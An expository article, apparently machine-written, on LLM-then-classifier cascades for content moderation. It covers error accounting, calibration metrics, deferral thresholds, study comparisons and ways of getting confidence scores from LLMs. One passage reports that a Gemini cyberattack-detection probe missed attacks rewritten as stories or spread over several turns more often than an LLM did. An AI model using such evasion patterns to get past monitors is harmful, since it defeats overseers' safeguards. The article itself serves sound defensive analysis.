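# Routing an LLM's uncertain verdicts to a trained classifier: what research on model cascades says about this safeguard against hallucinated judgements

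## The design and how its errors add up

A model cascade runs models in sequence, passing an item to a later model only if the earlier ones have not settled it. Engineers have built cascades mostly to save money, by having a cheap model handle the easy items and an expensive one handle the rest. A cascade can also guard against hallucination, the production of fluent statements that have no basis. In that version, a cheap large language model (LLM) judges every item, and a classifier trained on labelled examples takes over the items on which the LLM's confidence is low. The classifier is meant to correct the LLM's fabrications.

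### Screening posts against a written rule

Suppose a video-gaming forum lets its members discuss cheating but forbids them to offer or link to cheating software. The forum's operator gives an LLM this rule and a single post and asks whether the post breaks the rule. The LLM's answer, "violates the rule" or "does not violate the rule", is the verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open-weight models built for this job. Each takes a policy and a piece of content and returns a conclusion and its reasoning, and the operator can rewrite the policy without retraining the model. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the task in statistical terms as estimating the probability that content C violates policy P. Judging tasks outside moderation have the same form. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're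 Wrong?*, Burleigh (2026) had small language models decide whether a student's conversation with a chatbot satisfied one criterion of a mathematics rubric, so the verdict was "met" or "not met".

A hallucinated judgement is a verdict that is wrong, or that rests on invented grounds, though the model states it fluently. For example, suppose a forum member complains that an opponent used an automatic aiming program. The LLM answers that the post violates the rule because the rule prohibits naming cheat programs, but the rule contains no such clause. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on the gpt-oss-safeguard models warns that their reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language that does not match the policy in the prompt.

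An LLM can also reach a correct label on invented grounds. If a post does link to cheating software and the LLM flags it by citing the imaginary clause, the verdict is right but the explanation is false. A second model that outputs only labels can't correct the explanation, and a count of wrong labels won't include the error.

The operator trains the classifier on posts with gold labels, meaning labels from people or records that the operator trusts. For each new post, the classifier returns a probability for every label in a fixed set. Unlike the LLM, it doesn't use the text of the rule. As OpenAI explains, a traditional safety classifier has to infer the policy from what the posts labelled unsafe have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality samples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, though they have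 to be retrained when the policy changes.

Because the classifier writes no text, it cannot invent a clause. Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, writes that Jev "can't" hallucinate. Jev, from Almeida's company TypeSafe, is a decision model, a general-purpose classifier that answers typed questions with probabilities. The claim is true if hallucinating means making up text, but Jev's labels can still be wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, measured its accuracy at 81.0% on a set of students' chemistry answers and 77.1% on a set of chatbot replies from a health benchmark, so about one label in five was wrong. A classifier also doesn't explain its labels, so a moderator hearing an appeal may have only a probability, such as 0.83, and no reasoning to check. With an LLM, the moderator can read the reasoning and notice that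 it cites a clause that does not exist.

### Two meanings of "cascade"

For each post, a deferral rule determines whether the LLM's verdict stands or the post goes to the classifier. The rule usually compares a threshold with a confidence score, a number that should track how likely the verdict is to be right. With a threshold of 0.8, a verdict scored at 0.93 stands and is called a kept verdict. If the score is 0.64, the post goes to the classifier, whose label is final. A kept verdict that is wrong is called a confident error, and the classifier never receives the post.

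In this cascade, the LLM runs first and the classifier second. Many working systems use the opposite order. OpenAI, for instance, first runs small, fast classifiers to pick out content in a domain of interest, then has a reasoning model review that content.

In machine learning, "cascade" has two meanings. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) uses the one that applies to this safeguard: a sequence of models in which a deferral rule either stops at the current model's prediction or invokes the next model, which judges the item afresh. In Burleigh's experiment, a small and a large model likewise each scored all 2,100 decisions separately, and the small model's output never entered the large model's prompt.

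Elsewhere, "cascade" means that the first model's output becomes an input to the second. Cascade generalization, an older method of combining classifiers, adds one classifier's predictions to the data that the next one uses. Chains of LLM agents have the same structure, with a planner's output feeding a retriever, whose output feeds an executor. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that one component's overconfident mistakes in such a chain propagate directly into later steps.

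The safeguard sends the classifier only the post, so that its label is a separate check on the LLM's verdict. Suppose the forum's classifier also took the LLM's explanation as input. The imaginary clause would then be part of the evidence, and if explanations were a useful guide in the training data, the classifier might well confirm the fabrication. The LLM's output does carry information, so an engineer might still have reasons to include it.

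### Measuring confidence

A confidence score can be well calibrated without distinguishing correct verdicts from wrong ones. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the observed share of correct verdicts. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell from its scores which answers are wrong.

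Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. The evaluator sorts verdicts into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct verdicts, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. Suppose an LLM gives 600 verdicts at confidence 0.95, of which 540 are right, and 400 at confidence 0.70, of which 240 are right. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.10, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

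The other respect is discrimination, or how well confidence ranks right verdicts above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The 1,000 verdicts just described have an AUROC of 0.71.

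If the operator corrects the scores by replacing 0.95 with 0.90 and 0.70 with 0.60, the ECE falls to zero. The AUROC is still 0.71, because the verdicts are ranked in the same order. The model that always reports 0.7 has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. It is useless in a cascade because any threshold will either keep all its verdicts or defer all of them.

Burleigh's three small models differed in how well their confidence scores matched their accuracy when prompted for the probability that a verdict was correct. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had an AUROC of 0.857 and an ECE of 0.042. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano had an AUROC of 0.757 and an ECE of 0.073. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an AUROC of 0.678 and an ECE of 0.097, and used only three distinct confidence values across the 2,100 decisions.

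In that experiment the best-calibrated model was also the best at ranking its errors, but better calibration doesn't always come with better ranking. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) compared ways of extracting confidence from eleven open-weight LLMs on five classification datasets. The best-calibrated method had the model choose a phrase on a scale from "Not at all confident" to "Completely confident", but it was significantly worse at separating correct answers from errors than methods that read the probabilities of the model's output tokens.

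In a cascade, a deferral rule whose threshold is chosen on gold-labelled items needs only the order of the scores. Recalibration that preserves this order won't help the rule separate wrong verdicts from right ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC the less useful of the two measures for deployment because it ignores the confidence values themselves, but that is hard to accept for a cascade. Calibration is still modestly useful because, as Burleigh points out, a threshold on well-calibrated scores is more likely to carry over to a new setting.

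### The accounting rule

Every final label comes either from the LLM, on a kept item, or from the classifier, on a deferred one. The errors therefore add up simply:

**final errors = wrong kept verdicts + the classifier's errors on deferred items**

Jitkrittum and colleagues write the same sum in probabilities, as P(first model wrong, item kept) + P(second model wrong, item deferred). They look for the deferral rule that minimizes this sum while sending at most a given share of items to the second model. The sum excludes the LLM's mistakes on deferred items and whatever the classifier would have achieved on kept items.

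Take 10,000 posts. The LLM on its own is wrong on 1,500 of them. The deferral rule sends 3,000 posts to the classifier, including 1,000 that the LLM had wrong. The other 7,000 verdicts stand, and 500 of them are confident errors. What remains depends on the classifier:

| Classifier's errors on the 3,000 deferred posts | Confident errors among the 7,000 kept verdicts | Final errors | Cascade's accuracy |
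|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 95% |
| 700 | 500 | 1,200 | 88% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 | 85% |

Even a perfect classifier leaves 500 errors, a third of the original number, because it never receives the posts that contain them. Only a better confidence score or a different threshold can reduce that number. The score in this example already helps considerably, since 3,000 posts picked at random would have contained only about 450 of the LLM's errors, leaving 1,050 in posts the classifier never received.

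If the classifier makes 1,000 errors on the deferred posts, it does exactly as well as the LLM did there, and adding it gains the operator nothing. It helps only if it is wrong on fewer than one in three deferred posts. That may be hard to achieve, because the deferred posts are ones the LLM found hard, and the classifier may find them hard too. Suppose the classifier would be wrong on 1,000 of the full 10,000 posts, and all 1,000 are among those deferred. Its overall accuracy is then 90%, against the LLM's 85%, but the cascade's accuracy is still 85%. An operator who compared only the two models' overall accuracy would wrongly expect the cascade to improve on the LLM.

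The same mistake can arise with a common estimate of a cascade's error, which adds the kept share times the first model's error rate to the deferred share times the second model's. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses this approximation for a cascade in the opposite order, where a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations) comes first and an LLM takes the deferred examples, typically about 8% of the total. The formula is exact when each model's error rate is measured on the examples it decides, but it can be well off with overall rates. For the forum, overall rates would give 0.7 × 15% + 0.3 × 10%, or 1,350 errors in 10,000 posts, when the true number is 1,500. That estimate is 550 too high for the kept posts and 700 too low for the deferred ones.

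The accounting rule also doesn't show how often the classifier replaces a right verdict with a wrong one. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026), a study of when to send an LLM's moderation verdicts to human reviewers, sorts outcomes by whether the verdict was right and whether the system trusted it. On the forum, the system keeps 6,500 right verdicts and 500 wrong ones, and sends 2,000 right verdicts and 1,000 wrong ones to the classifier. In the cost formula the paper uses, escalating a right verdict only wastes a reviewer's time. When a classifier takes the reviewer's place, it may get some of those 2,000 posts wrong.

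The 700 errors in the table's middle row might, for example, consist of 400 LLM errors that the classifier repeated and 300 correct verdicts that it overturned. The classifier would then have corrected 600 verdicts and made 300 wrong, for a net gain of 300. An operator who records only the total cannot tell whether the 1,000 errors in the bottom row come from a classifier that agrees with the LLM on every deferred post or from one that corrects 500 verdicts and overturns 500 that were right.

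In a cascade, the first model must do worse on the items it defers than on those it keeps, and the second model must do better than the first on the deferred items. Burleigh tested both conditions with Claude Haiku as the first model and the larger Claude Opus 4.6 as the second. Haiku's kappa, a measure of agreement with human raters beyond chance, was 0.831 on the decisions it kept and 0.211 on the 139 it deferred. Opus reached 0.471 on those 139. Both conditions also apply when the second stage is a trained classifier, but Opus's result does not show that a classifier would do better than the first model on the deferred items.

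The safeguard depends on whether the LLM's confidence is low when it fabricates and whether the classifier is right where the LLM is wrong. If the LLM cites its imaginary clause at a confidence of 0.95, the verdict stands, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evaluations in which leading LLMs presented fabricated court decisions with complete confidence. The classifier may also share the LLM's errors. Rao and Callison-Burch found that LLM judges were mostly wrong in the same places as Jev, although models that work so differently might be expected to fail on different items.

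## Choosing which model goes first and which verdicts may be final

Before tuning any threshold, the forum's operator has to decide which model sees every post and which of that model's verdicts are final. The best-known cascade in machine learning, the face detector in *Rapid Object Detection Using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (2001), has a strict rule about which verdicts are final. Viola and Jones designed it to find faces fast enough for live video.

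### The Viola-Jones face detector

The detector moves a small square window over a picture, at many positions and sizes, and has to decide each time whether the window contains a face. A typical picture yields about 50,000 windows and at most a few dozen faces, so nearly all the work lies in dismissing background. Viola and Jones (2004), in *Robust Real-Time Face Detection*, describe a finished version that handles each window like this:

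1. A first classifier computes two features, which compare the brightness of neighbouring rectangles. One of them relies on the eyes usually being darker than the cheeks.
2. If the window fails this test, the detector discards it for good. The test removes about half of the non-faces and keeps close to 100% of the faces.
3. A window that passes goes to a second classifier with ten features, which rejects 80% of non-faces and again keeps almost every face.
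4. Further classifiers, most of them larger, repeat the procedure. There are 38 stages, and only a window that passes all of them counts as a face.

Early stages can therefore reject a window but never accept one, which saves a great deal of computing. The whole cascade contains over 80,000 operations, but the average window in a difficult test set took only 270 processor instructions.

Several stages that are poor detectors on their own can form an excellent detector in sequence, because their pass rates multiply. Suppose each of ten stages keeps 99% of the faces that reach it and 30% of the non-faces. About 90% of the faces (0.99¹⁰) and 0.0006% of the non-faces (0.30¹⁰) survive all ten stages. In a picture with 50,000 windows, that is 0.3 false alarms on average.

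The same multiplication also lowers the share of faces the cascade finds, because ten stages that each lose 1% of the faces together lose almost 10%. Later stages can't recover a face that an earlier one rejected, so if the first stage keeps 95% of the faces, the cascade can't find more than 95%. Likewise, the classifier can't correct the forum's confident errors, because it never receives them.

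Viola and Jones therefore lowered each stage's threshold until it kept nearly every face, and accepted the resulting false alarms. Their learning algorithm, AdaBoost, builds a classifier by adding one simple test per round, and normally reduces total errors, whether missed faces or false alarms. In *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, they also changed the training to give missed faces extra weight in every round. When both versions of the full detector were set to find 91% of the faces, the one trained this way produced half as many false alarms.

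When Viola and Jones compared a single 200-feature face classifier with a cascade of ten 20-feature stages, the two were about equally accurate, but the cascade was almost ten times faster. Their face detector therefore offers no evidence that adding a second stage to catch fabrications will improve accuracy. Later stages also raise more false alarms at any given detection rate, because the image windows that pass the first stage are harder to classify than typical ones. The forum's classifier will likewise receive an unusually hard selection of posts.

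### One-sided and two-sided exits

A first stage has a one-sided exit if only one kind of verdict can be final there, and a two-sided exit if either kind can. The face detector's exit is one-sided because only an early "non-face" is final. The safeguard, as described so far, has a two-sided exit because any LLM verdict with high enough confidence is final, whether it is "violates" or "does not violate".

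The difference matters when the two kinds of mistake have different costs. Take the forum's 10,000 posts again, where the LLM keeps 7,000 verdicts and 500 of them are wrong. Suppose 6,000 of the kept verdicts are "does not violate", including 200 missed violations, and 1,000 are "violates", including 300 false alarms. The operator could make both kinds final, or only one:

| Confident LLM verdicts that are final | Posts sent to the classifier | Missed violations with no second look | False alarms with no second look |
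|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds | 3,000 | 200 | 300 |
| Only "does not violate" | 4,000 | 200 | 0 |
| Only "violates" | 9,000 | 0 | 300 |

If a miss is worse than a false alarm, the last row is the natural choice, because the classifier checks every dismissal. This sends 90% of the posts to the classifier, which is the cheaper model to run. If the second model were the more expensive one, sending it that many posts would defeat the purpose of the cascade.

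The second look can also introduce errors. Suppose the classifier finds half of the 200 missed violations but wrongly flags 5% of the 5,800 harmless posts that the LLM had correctly dismissed. The forum then catches 100 more violations and gets 290 new false alarms. The change is worthwhile only if a missed violation does more than 2.9 times as much harm as a false alarm. An operator who isn't sure of that could keep a two-sided exit and require more confidence for a dismissal than for a flag, say 0.97 versus 0.80.

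Viola and Jones also cared more about misses, yet they made dismissals final because running every stage on every window would have been too slow. This was acceptable because they had measured that the first stage lost almost no faces. The LLM in this example is far less reliable. The posts it keeps include 900 violations, and it dismisses 200 of them.

*Retrieval-Augmented Classification of Environmental Mitigations in Hydropower Licensing Documents* (Yoon, Ruggles and colleagues, 2026) applies such a filter to text. In US hydropower licences, environmental obligations such as building a fish passage are scattered through long documents. The project used BERT to pick out the paragraphs that contain an obligation. BERT is an encoder, a language model that reads a whole passage and outputs numbers instead of text, and training on labelled examples turns it into a classifier. An LLM then sorted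 the selected paragraphs into 135 categories.

Of 5,860 test paragraphs, 753 contained an obligation. The filter sent 693 of these to the LLM, which never received the other 60. The filter also sent 406 paragraphs that contained no obligation. Yoon and colleagues accepted these false alarms deliberately, because in licensing a missed obligation is worse than a false alarm.

Yoon and colleagues then tried to make the filter more precise by retraining it with 300 synthetic paragraphs that only resembled obligations. Its precision, the share of selected paragraphs that contained an obligation, rose from 0.631 to 0.695, but the number of missed paragraphs rose from 60 to 161. The pipeline's overall Micro-F1 stayed at 0.524. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (the share of true cases found), and Micro-F1 computes it over all categories pooled. The Micro-F1 alone would not have revealed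 the 101 additional missed paragraphs. They went back to the original filter.

### From the cheap model to the expensive one

LLM researchers kept the cheap first stage but dropped the one-sided exit. *Gatekeeper* (2025) traces model cascades from Viola and Jones to language models, where they are again used mainly because they are cheaper to run. An influential early example was FrugalGPT, which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou presented in 2023. It queried a list of LLMs in order, and a small trained model scored each answer to decide whether to stop.

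Later systems have the same outline. *ConfTuner* (2025) used the stronger GPT-4o to refine between 100 and 400 of the least confident answers from LLaMA, an open-weight model. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) still describes the typical cascade as starting with a lower-cost model and either returning its answer or forwarding the query. An answer can be final at any stage if it meets the acceptance criterion.

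Designers of these cascades can usually expect the later model to be better overall, because they pay more for it. An operator who sends posts from an LLM to a small classifier cannot assume that the classifier is better overall.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* gives a precise form of the two-sided exit. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their probe gives each prompt a score, and two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, divide the scores into three ranges:

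- **Score at or below τ₁:** the prompt counts as harmless, and the verdict is final.
- **Score between τ₁ and τ₂:** the prompt goes to an LLM, whose verdict is final.
- **Score at or above τ₂:** the prompt counts as an attack, and the verdict is final.

An operator can set the two thresholds independently and so make one exit stricter than the other. If τ₁ is below every possible score, no dismissal is final and only "attack" verdicts can be. If τ₂ is above every possible score, only dismissals can be final, as in the face detector.

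On a weighted measure of error, the selected probe alone scored 2.64%, against 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the LLMs. When the researchers sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, the combined error fell below that of either model alone, though sending still more eventually raised it. They estimate that a cascade can beat Flash at about one fiftieth of its cost. If every call to Flash cost the same, sending it 8% of prompts would cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all, so the lower figure presumably reflects other thresholds or cheaper prompts. The evidence for greater accuracy is weaker than that for the saving, because most of the confidence intervals overlap.

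These thresholds would not suit a forum where missed attacks matter more than false alarms. The error measure used to choose them counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and the researchers wanted almost never to flag an innocent user. The forum's operator could use the same rule but would have to choose the thresholds with different weights.

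### Measured cascades with the classifier first

Most measured combinations of a trained classifier and an LLM put the classifier first. A study of patents gives unusually full results. In *Large Language Models, Encoder Architectures and Hybrid Approaches for Patent Classification*, Emer, Lippi and colleagues (2026) trained a patent-specific version of BERT and fine-tuned an open-weight LLM, Qwen3.5-9B, to assign patents to the subclasses of an official technology scheme. The BERT model classified all 10,000 test patents, and the LLM then reclassified those the BERT model was least certain about.

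| Share of patents sent to the LLM | Encoder's Micro-F1 on those patents | Micro-F1 after the LLM's revision |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.210 | 0.338 |
| 5% | 0.298 | 0.378 |
| 10% | 0.377 | 0.418 |
| 20% | 0.448 | 0.451 |

The LLM helped most where the encoder was least certain. When the cascade sent 20% of patents to the LLM, the gain on those patents almost vanished, because the encoder handled the additional ones about as well. Over the whole test set, however, the cascade did no better than the encoder alone. The encoder reached a Micro-F1 of 0.616, and the cascade reached 0.614 when it sent 5% of patents to the LLM.

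The score on the revised patents can rise while the total falls slightly, because Micro-F1 is not an average over patents. An extra label raises a group's F1 only if its chance of being right exceeds half the group's current F1. If the LLM added labels that were right a quarter of the time, they would raise the score on the uncertain patents, where the threshold is below 0.19, and lower the total, where it is about 0.31. It is unclear whether this happened in the patent study. Either way, a gain on the deferred items doesn't guarantee a gain on the measure the operator cares about.

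A second model can help even if it is weaker overall. In *Best of Both Worlds*, Mathur, Popuri and colleagues (2026) sorted written survey responses at Walmart into 16 topics. Their RoBERTa classifier, a relative of BERT, had an F1 of 96%, while GPT-3.5, an LLM now several generations old, had 83%. Sending GPT-3.5 only the responses on which RoBERTa's confidence was below 0.5 raised the F1 to 97.5%, at 4.4% of the cost of using GPT-3.5 for everything. GPT-3.5 must have been better than RoBERTa on the few responses it received, despite its much lower overall score.

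Similarly accurate models can also complement each other. *Automatic Posology Structuration* (2025) combined an older system for extracting dosage instructions from prescriptions (85% accurate) with a fine-tuned LLM (84%). When the older system's confidence fell below 0.8, the LLM also gave an answer, and the more confident of the two was used. The combination was 91% accurate.

Sometimes the second model is better than the first, and the cascade sends it most of the inputs. In *When to Call an LLM* (2026), a study of emotion recognition in conversations, the first model, a classifier, scored 0.581 on one dataset, and the LLM scored 0.632. The best threshold for that dataset sent 59% of inputs to the LLM.

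These results carry over to the safeguard only in part. The Walmart study shows that a second model can improve a cascade even if it isn't the better model overall, which is encouraging for a small classifier placed behind a strong LLM. But all of these studies selected the items for the second model by the classifier's uncertainty. Selecting them by an LLM's uncertainty would produce a different set, and a classifier might do no better than the LLM on those items.

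### When an LLM belongs first

Very few published tests appear to use the safeguard's order, in which an LLM hands its uncertain verdicts to a trained classifier. *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?* (2026), a study of credit default, includes a fairly similar design. It adds the LLM's label and confidence to the inputs of a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. But the forest judges every client, not just those the LLM is unsure about, and treats the LLM's output as evidence, which is the other meaning of "cascade". The case for putting an LLM first therefore rests on comparisons between the two kinds of model and on argument.

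One argument for putting the LLM first is that it can be used without labelled examples. Mathur and colleagues estimate that their RoBERTa classifier cost about $11,000, mostly for human labelling, whereas GPT-3.5 classified 10,000 responses for $16. At those prices, and ignoring accuracy, the classifier would become cheaper only after about 6.9 million responses.

The argument is weak for this safeguard, though, because its second stage is a trained classifier, so the operator needs labels whichever model goes first. Even an LLM used alone needs a labelled test set to measure its performance, as *Automatic, Real-time Classification of User Feedback Using Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Training may also need only a modest number of labels. *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024) found that small specialised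 models needed about 100 labelled examples on average to match general ones. However, tasks with only two labels, like the forum's, needed significantly more, and today's LLMs are harder to match than the ones it tested.

Changing categories are a better reason, because the LLM needs only a new prompt to apply a new rule, while the classifier needs new labels and retraining. In the hydropower study, an extreme case, 40 of the 135 categories had no training examples. BERT scored zero on these unseen categories, while an LLM given the written definitions scored 0.556, although only two of them appeared in the test. On common categories, BERT scored higher, at 0.448 to the LLM's 0.400.

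Putting the LLM first solves only part of this problem. If the forum forbids something new, the rewritten prompt applies to the verdicts that the LLM keeps, but the uncertain ones still go to a classifier that was trained without examples of the new offence. Until the operator retrains the classifier, it would be better to send those posts to a person.

An LLM may also handle unfamiliar material better than a classifier. In the Gemini study, the selected probe missed 42% of the attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. On attacks that unfolded over several turns, the probe missed 26% and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%. If users of the forum keep inventing new ways to advertise cheating software, a classifier that goes first could confidently dismiss posts unlike anything in its training data.

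Against these advantages stands the evidence that trained classifiers are often more accurate on fixed categories. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, compared three encoders with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four public datasets. The table shows the best F1 of each kind, with the LLMs working from instructions alone:

| Dataset | Best trained encoder | Best LLM without examples |
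|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 94.6% | 91.4% |
| SST-2 (sentiment of phrases) | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| DBPedia (types of entity) | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| IMDB (sentiment of film reviews) | 94.8% | 96.5% |

The encoders had between 25,000 and 560,000 training examples, far more than most forums could supply. When Valdes Gonzalez put a few examples in the prompt, Claude matched the encoders on SST-2. Newer models have since replaced both LLMs and may reverse more of these results. In *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, Huynh and Pham (2026) found that a leading commercial LLM identified posts from an anxiety forum better than fine-tuned encoders did, although they had expected fine-tuning to win. The LLM scored an F1 of 0.846 without any training on the task, and the best encoder scored 0.831 after training on almost 30,000 posts.

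Their study also found that the models relied partly on keywords, a weakness that a forum's operator should look for. About 69% of the anxiety posts contained the word "anxiety" or a variant of it. When Huynh and Pham deleted such words, every model they retested got worse, by between 8.6 and 25.4 points, and an LLM used without training lost the least. A classifier for the gaming forum could learn that posts naming a cheat program tend to break the rule. Its verdicts would then match the LLM's imaginary clause about naming cheat programs, even though the classifier was never given that clause.

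The difference in cost is less open to dispute. On the film reviews, Valdes Gonzalez estimated $33 per million requests for RoBERTa and $1,175 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppose the first stage defers 30% of the reviews:

- **LLM first:** $1,175 + 0.3 × $33 ≈ $1,185
- **Classifier first:** $33 + 0.3 × $1,175 ≈ $385

Once the LLM has judged every review, having the classifier judge them all too would add $33, or less than 3%, to the cost. Cost is therefore no reason to withhold the LLM's confident verdicts from the classifier, and the forum could easily afford the one-sided exit, which sends the classifier 9,000 of every 10,000 posts. The only good reason to let a confident LLM verdict stand is that it is more likely to be right than the classifier's label.

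If the rule is stable and the operator has thousands of gold-labelled posts, the classifier should go first unless a test on the operator's own data favours the LLM. The LLM is the better candidate if the rule changes often, if many categories have few examples, or if it is measurably more accurate than the classifier on the posts it would decide itself rather than pass on. For those posts, it also gives moderators written reasons they can check.

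Deferral is harder when the LLM goes first. An encoder provides a probability for every label, which the operator can calibrate and compare with a threshold. Valdes Gonzalez notes that commercial LLM services typically return only the label, or a stand-in for likelihood that isn't comparable between providers or model versions. The operator then needs another way to estimate how sure the LLM is.

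## Getting a usable confidence score from the LLM

An LLM that judges forum posts writes text, but a deferral rule needs a number. Engineers commonly use four kinds of score. Stated confidence and agreement across repeated samples need only the model's output. P(True) and label probabilities also need the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, the words or parts of words it writes one at a time.

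### How to compute each score

Stated confidence is a number or phrase that the operator asks the LLM to add to its verdict, such as "violates the rule, 85%". Any LLM can provide this, and it adds only a few tokens to the reply.

To measure agreement, the operator submits the same post several times, with some randomness in the LLM's word choice. The most frequent verdict becomes the final one, and its share of the samples is the confidence score. If eight samples out of ten are "violates", the score is 0.8. This also works with any LLM, but ten samples cost about ten times as much as one.

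To compute P(True), the operator prompts the LLM a second time, showing it the post and the verdict and asking whether the verdict is correct. P(True) is the probability of "True" as the next token, divided by the sum of the probabilities of "True" and "False".

The last method gets the verdict and the confidence score from one call, using the probabilities the LLM assigns to the permitted labels just before it writes the verdict. Suppose the LLM gives "violates" a probability of 0.72 and "does not violate" 0.08, with the other 0.20 spread over openings such as "Answer:". The operator ignores those openings and divides 0.72 by the two labels' total of 0.80, which gives a confidence of 0.90.

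Labels of several tokens are harder to score because some share their first tokens. Cook and Song arrange the permitted labels as a tree that branches wherever two labels diverge. On a five-step sentiment scale, "very positive" and "very negative" share their first token. If "very" has a probability of 0.7 at the first branch and "negative" has 0.9 at the second, the label "very negative" gets 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Steps where only one token is permitted can be skipped, which saved 88% to 96% of the steps on the three largest label sets. The forum's two labels diverge at the first token, so its operator needs only the simple calculation.

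The operator can always read the token probabilities of an open-weight model, but commercial services don't always provide them. Hu obtained them for OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini but not for gpt-5.4-mini, a reasoning model whose interface hides them (*Safety-Flag*, 2026). Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé could not get them for Claude 3.7 Sonnet through Amazon's Bedrock service (*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, 2026).

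### Eleven models on five datasets

Cook and Song made the broadest comparison of these scores for classification. They tested eleven open-weight LLMs, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on five label sets. The smallest set had three labels, for whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't settle it, and the largest had 151, for what the user of a virtual assistant wants. None of the models had been trained on the tasks, and none reasoned in writing before answering.

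The table gives averages over nine of the models. It leaves out two small Llama models, one of which was right on only about a quarter of the items.

| Confidence score | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across 10 samples | 0.724 | 0.569 | 0.254 |
| Stated percentage, after the label | 0.722 | 0.658 | 0.212 |
| Stated phrase, after the label | 0.723 | 0.636 | 0.150 |
| P(True) | 0.724 | 0.741 | 0.227 |
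| Token probabilities of the full labels | 0.723 | 0.764 | 0.223 |
| The same, averaged over the tokens that offer a choice | 0.723 | 0.754 | 0.185 |
| Token probabilities of letters that stand for the labels | 0.683 | 0.766 | 0.247 |

Methods based on token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.77, and methods that use only the output had 0.57 to 0.66. This means token probabilities ranked a right verdict above a wrong one about three times in four, and a stated percentage did so about two times in three. The choice of score hardly affected accuracy, except that replacing the labels with letters lowered it by several points.

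For all nine models, token probabilities separated errors from correct answers better than a stated percentage did, but the difference varied a great deal. For Gemma 4 E4B, the AUROC was 0.787 with token probabilities and 0.748 with a stated percentage. For Qwen 3.5 4B, it fell from 0.786 to 0.531, which is little better than chance. An operator who has to rely on stated confidence should therefore test the particular model. Some commercial models do well with stated confidence, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in Burleigh's rubric experiment. Asking for the label before the confidence also helps, since the opposite order lowered the average AUROC from 0.658 to 0.618.

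The stated phrases had the lowest ECE, but this may be partly due to how Cook and Song turned them into numbers. They counted "Very confident" as 80% and "Completely confident" as 100%. The models were right on about 72% of the items, so a model that always answered "Very confident" would have had an ECE of only about 0.08. Different numbers would have changed the ECE but not the AUROC.

The two measures diverged widely for Gemma 4 31B, the most accurate model. Its token probabilities had an ECE of 0.192, barely better than the 0.199 that would result from giving every label a probability of 1, yet their AUROC was 0.763. Nearly all the probabilities must have been close to 1, but those for wrong labels tended to be slightly lower. A deferral rule can use such small differences if its threshold is high enough.

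Agreement did worst, probably because the samples were drawn at a temperature of 0.5, which makes likely tokens even likelier. With two single-token labels, this setting raises a probability of 0.90 to 0.988, so ten samples will all agree about 88% of the time. If the LLM's original probability is 0.99, they will agree almost every time. Posts at either level usually score 1.0, so the deferral rule treats them the same. A higher temperature would separate them better, but the estimate would still be rough. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, calculates that estimating a probability to within 0.10 can take 97 samples, and to within 0.05 can take 385. Reading the token probability gives the same information from one call.

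### Content moderation and conflicting results

Hu tested a task much closer to the forum's. Six open-weight LLMs had to either flag or not flag each of about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks. Hu compared the confidence scores by sorting the verdicts from most to least confident and averaging the error rate over every possible cut-off. A lower average is better, and a random order gives the model's overall error rate.

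Token probabilities did best for all six models. For Gemma-2-9B, which was wrong on 17.3% of the items, they gave an average error of 0.082. Stated confidence gave 0.097, and agreement gave 0.163, only slightly better than a random order. Deferring the half of Gemma's verdicts with the lowest token probabilities left an error rate of 8.4% on the rest.

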